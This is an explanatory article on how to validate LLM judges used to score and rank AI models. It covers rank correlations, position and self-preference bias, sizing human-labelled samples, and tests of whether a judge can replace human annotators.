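Consistency between repeated runs can't replace these checks. In *Reliability without Validity*, the small open model Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but had the worst position bias of the 21 judges, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The paper recommends at least three repeated runs, both answer orders, and two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

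### A model report

Even a short table can show much more than a coefficient. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *DR3-Eval*, tested AI agents that write research reports. They used GPT-5.1 as the main judge, then had other models judge six of the agents again. These are the ranks that three of the judges gave, with the model behind each agent at the top:

| Judge | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
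|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen-Max | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Xie and colleagues summarise the agreement as a mean Spearman's rho of 0.924 over three alternative judges, including Claude Sonnet 4. The table is more informative because it shows that Gemini-2.5-Pro ranked itself second, up from third. It also lets readers see that the original table counts one swap for Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge when there are two.

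Xie and colleagues suspect that judges favour models from their own series. This could explain why Gemini ranked itself higher and Qwen-Max ranked Qwen3-235B higher. But Gemini made the same change to Qwen3-235B's rank, so Qwen-Max may not have been favouring its own series. The difference might instead come from GPT-5.1 favouring GPT-4.1.

Ranks also hide how large a disagreement is. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-5.1 scores GPT-4.1 only 1 to 2 points above Qwen3-235B, but it scores Claude Sonnet 4 between 7 and 9 points above Gemini-2.5-Pro. Reversing the second pair would be a much more serious disagreement. However, the main results may cover different reports than those in the check, since they rank Claude Sonnet 4 above GLM-4.7.

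For GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a full report could read like this:

> GPT-4-1106-preview and Claude 3 Opus compared nine models' answers to 500 prompts with GPT-4-0314's answers, judging each pair of answers in both orders. Each model's score is its win rate, and the correlations are between the two judges' scores, with one point per model. Kendall's tau is 0.50 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.81, treating the models as a sample), and Pearson's r is 0.85 (0.43 to 0.97). GPT-4's scores range from 23.0 to 78.0, with four models within 1.8 points of each other. The judges order nine of the 36 pairs of models differently. Claude's scores are 11.2 points higher on average, with limits of agreement from −8.7 to +31.0. Only three models come from neither judge's company, which is too few to calculate a useful correlation. On a larger set of models, Spearman's rho with Chatbot Arena's human ranking is 0.94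 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for Claude.

A table should go with it:

| Evaluated model | Rank from GPT-4 | Rank from Claude | Claude's score minus GPT-4's | Lower-ranked models that Claude puts ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 1 | 1 | −1.7 | None |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2 | +11.4 | None |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | +16.8 | None |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4 | 4 | +14.6 | None |
| GPT-4-0613 | 5 | 9 | −7.3 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Mixtral, Yi-34B, Starling-7B |
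| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 6 | 8 | +9.9 | Mixtral, Yi-34B, Starling-7B |
| Mixtral | 7 | 7 | +11.4 | Yi-34B, Starling-7B |
| Yi-34B | 8 | 5 | +23.5 | None |
| Starling-7B | 9 | 6 | +22.0 | None |

Removing one company's models at a time leaves six models, which is still few but more informative than three. Without the Claude models, tau falls from 0.50 to −0.20, because the judges rank nine of the remaining 15 pairs in opposite order. Without OpenAI's models, tau rises to 0.73. Much of the agreement in the full list therefore comes from both judges placing the Claude models between GPT-4-0125-preview and the rest.

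The human evidence is the weakest part of this report. Arena voters judged answers to their own questions, not to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts. Labels for those prompts would require experts, which Li and colleagues considered too expensive for a whole benchmark, though labeling a sample would cost much less.

### Matching the evidence to the decision

How much of this evidence a researcher needs depends on what the scores are for:

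| Decision | Is a high rank correlation enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a broad ranking | Mostly, if it covers many models | The reversed pairs, and a human reference before calling the order correct |
| Choosing between two close models | No | Each judge's lead for that pair, with an interval, and human labels for the pair |
| Reporting absolute scores | No | Limits of agreement, and human labels for each model |
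| Claiming that a new model beats a rival | No | A judge from neither company, and people's choices between the two models' answers |
| Using verdicts as training data | No | Answer-level agreement, a test for position bias, and known answers where they exist |

For a broad ranking, a high correlation supports the claim that the order hardly depends on which of the two judges produced it. A few reversals between adjacent models do little harm if the leaderboard marks those models as tied.

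The correlation over the whole list is almost irrelevant to a comparison of two close models. GPT-4 scores GPT-3.5-Turbo 1.4 points above Mixtral, and Claude scores it 0.1 points below. The sensible conclusion is that neither judge can separate them. That would hold even if tau over all nine models were 0.95.

Absolute scores need the most caution. A company that uses only models with a win rate above 40% would accept Yi-34B if Claude were the judge (46.6%) but reject it if GPT-4 were (23.1%). Reporting only the average, 34.9%, would hide this disagreement. Readers can learn about such gaps from the limits of agreement, but they need human labels to tell which score is closer to people's preferences.

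A claim that one model beats another is most convincing when the judge is likely to favour the loser. Claude 3 Opus, as a judge, scored GPT-4-0125-preview 4.5 points higher than itself, so self-preference can't explain the result. If Claude's scores are about as precise as GPT-4's, the 95% interval for this lead is roughly 1 to 8 points. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was 17.6 points. Together, the two sets of scores support the claim that GPT-4-0125-preview was better on these prompts, but not that it was better by a wide margin.

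The quality of training data depends on individual verdicts, so model-level correlations are weak evidence of it. Keeping only the verdicts on which two judges agree removes some mistakes but leaves those the judges share, and a model trained on the data may learn them. This filtering also removes many of the harder comparisons, from which the model might have learned the most.

### Choosing and sizing the human-labelled set

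A human-labelled set should use the same kinds of prompts, evaluated models and instructions as the main comparison. The labellers should not know which model wrote an answer. The number of labels needed depends on the question being studied.

To find out which of two judges is more often right, the useful comparisons are those on which they disagree. On each of these, suppose that exactly one judge matches the human label. This table gives the number of disputed comparisons needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level:

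| Disputes in which the better judge is right | Disputed comparisons to label |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |

If the judges disagree on 20% of comparisons, a random sample would need 970 labels, five times the 194 needed when labelling only the disputes. But labelling only disputes can't reveal errors that both judges make, so some labels should go to verdicts on which they agree.

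Estimating how much a judge favours a particular model requires a separate sample of that model's answers. If each answer counts as a win or a loss, and the judge and people disagree on 20% of them, the 95% margin of error is at most about 1.96 × √0.2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled answers. This is 9 points with 100 answers and 5 points with 300. Spreading 100 labels over nine models gives about 11 each, far too few to measure the judge's preference for any one model.

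A third question is whether a judge can replace a human annotator. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the judge or that annotator agrees better with the others. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Ann and Ben prefer answer A, Cleo prefers B, and the judge prefers A. When the test leaves out Cleo, the judge agrees with both remaining people and Cleo agrees with neither, so the judge does better than Cleo. When it leaves out Ann, she and the judge each agree with one of the two remaining people, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

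Over 100 comparisons, the judge might do better than Cleo on 15, worse on 18 and equally well on 67. The judge then does at least as well as Cleo on 82% of comparisons, and Cleo at least as well as the judge on 85%. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test subtracts an allowance, *ε*, from the person's percentage before comparing the two. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators and 10 for crowd-workers.

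In this example, the judge's 82% is significantly better than 85 − 20 = 65% (p = 0.002), but not significantly better than 85 − 10 = 75% (p = 0.11). The test repeats this comparison for each person, corrects for the number of comparisons, and passes the judge if the result is significant for at least half of the people.

The choice of *ε* can therefore decide the result, and a judge can pass while doing slightly worse than the annotators it replaces. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with four judges, nearly all passed on every dataset when *ε* was above 30 points, and nearly all failed when it was below 5. Researchers should choose *ε* before seeing the results. They should also report how well the annotators agree with each other, because weak annotators can make a judge look good.

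None of the six judges that Calderon and colleagues tested passed on MT-Bench with the basic prompt, even with *ε* at 20 points. On average, GPT-4o did at least as well as the left-out person 77% of the time. There may have been too little data for a clear result, since only about two people had labelled each comparison.

The test also requires the same people to label every item, which rules out data such as Chatbot Arena's votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement but still needs at least three labels per item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement among the three changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04.

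Human agreement on a set of summary ratings was 0.60. Adding Gemini-3.1 Pro raised it to 0.65, while adding GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54, a larger drop than the test allows. Across 201 combinations of judge and dataset, judges passed in 35% with the default prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each judge.

Omar and colleagues could check the test against correct answers on one dataset of image labels. Of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough, but the test is only meaningful if people agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues recommend a human agreement of at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

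Both tests pool answers from different models, so a judge could pass and still favour one model. Neither test can detect mistakes that people and judges share. When a question has a correct answer, that answer is a better standard than another human label.

### Why the check has to be repeated for each task

Two judges that agree about one quality may disagree about another, even when they read the same text. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, score 1,946 conference calls in which company managers answered analysts' questions. All seven received the same definitions, scales and instructions. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52, but it depended heavily on what they were scoring:

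| Quality scored | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 |
| Innovation | 0.76 |
| Integrity | 0.32 |
| Share of words giving specific information | 0.23 |

These correlations compare scores for single texts, so they resemble answer-level correlations more than model-level ones. Some of the low values may arise because the calls differ little in the quality being scored. For example, managers of large companies may all sound about equally honest.

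The last row is surprising because the task had the clearest rule. The models had to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and scale the count by the length of the text. They had no counting tools, which may explain the poor agreement. A detailed scoring guide therefore doesn't guarantee that judges will apply it the same way.

Agreement didn't improve either when Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the cases in which both models reported high confidence. When they averaged the seven models' scores, the rankings of the calls met a common reliability threshold of 0.80 on ten of the 13 measures, but the scores themselves met it on only five.

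Agreement with people also varies by task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels mark correct answers. Calderon and colleagues found that agreement varied even within one dataset, where people rated chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers on ten aspects. All six judges passed the test on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other aspects. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 medical studies, also reports that judges' reliability varies substantially between tasks.

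If a judge is meant to work in several domains, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it separately in each, correcting for the total number of tests, and reporting how many domains it passes in. With hundreds of domains, collecting enough labels for each may be impractical, and they leave open how to choose a representative sample.
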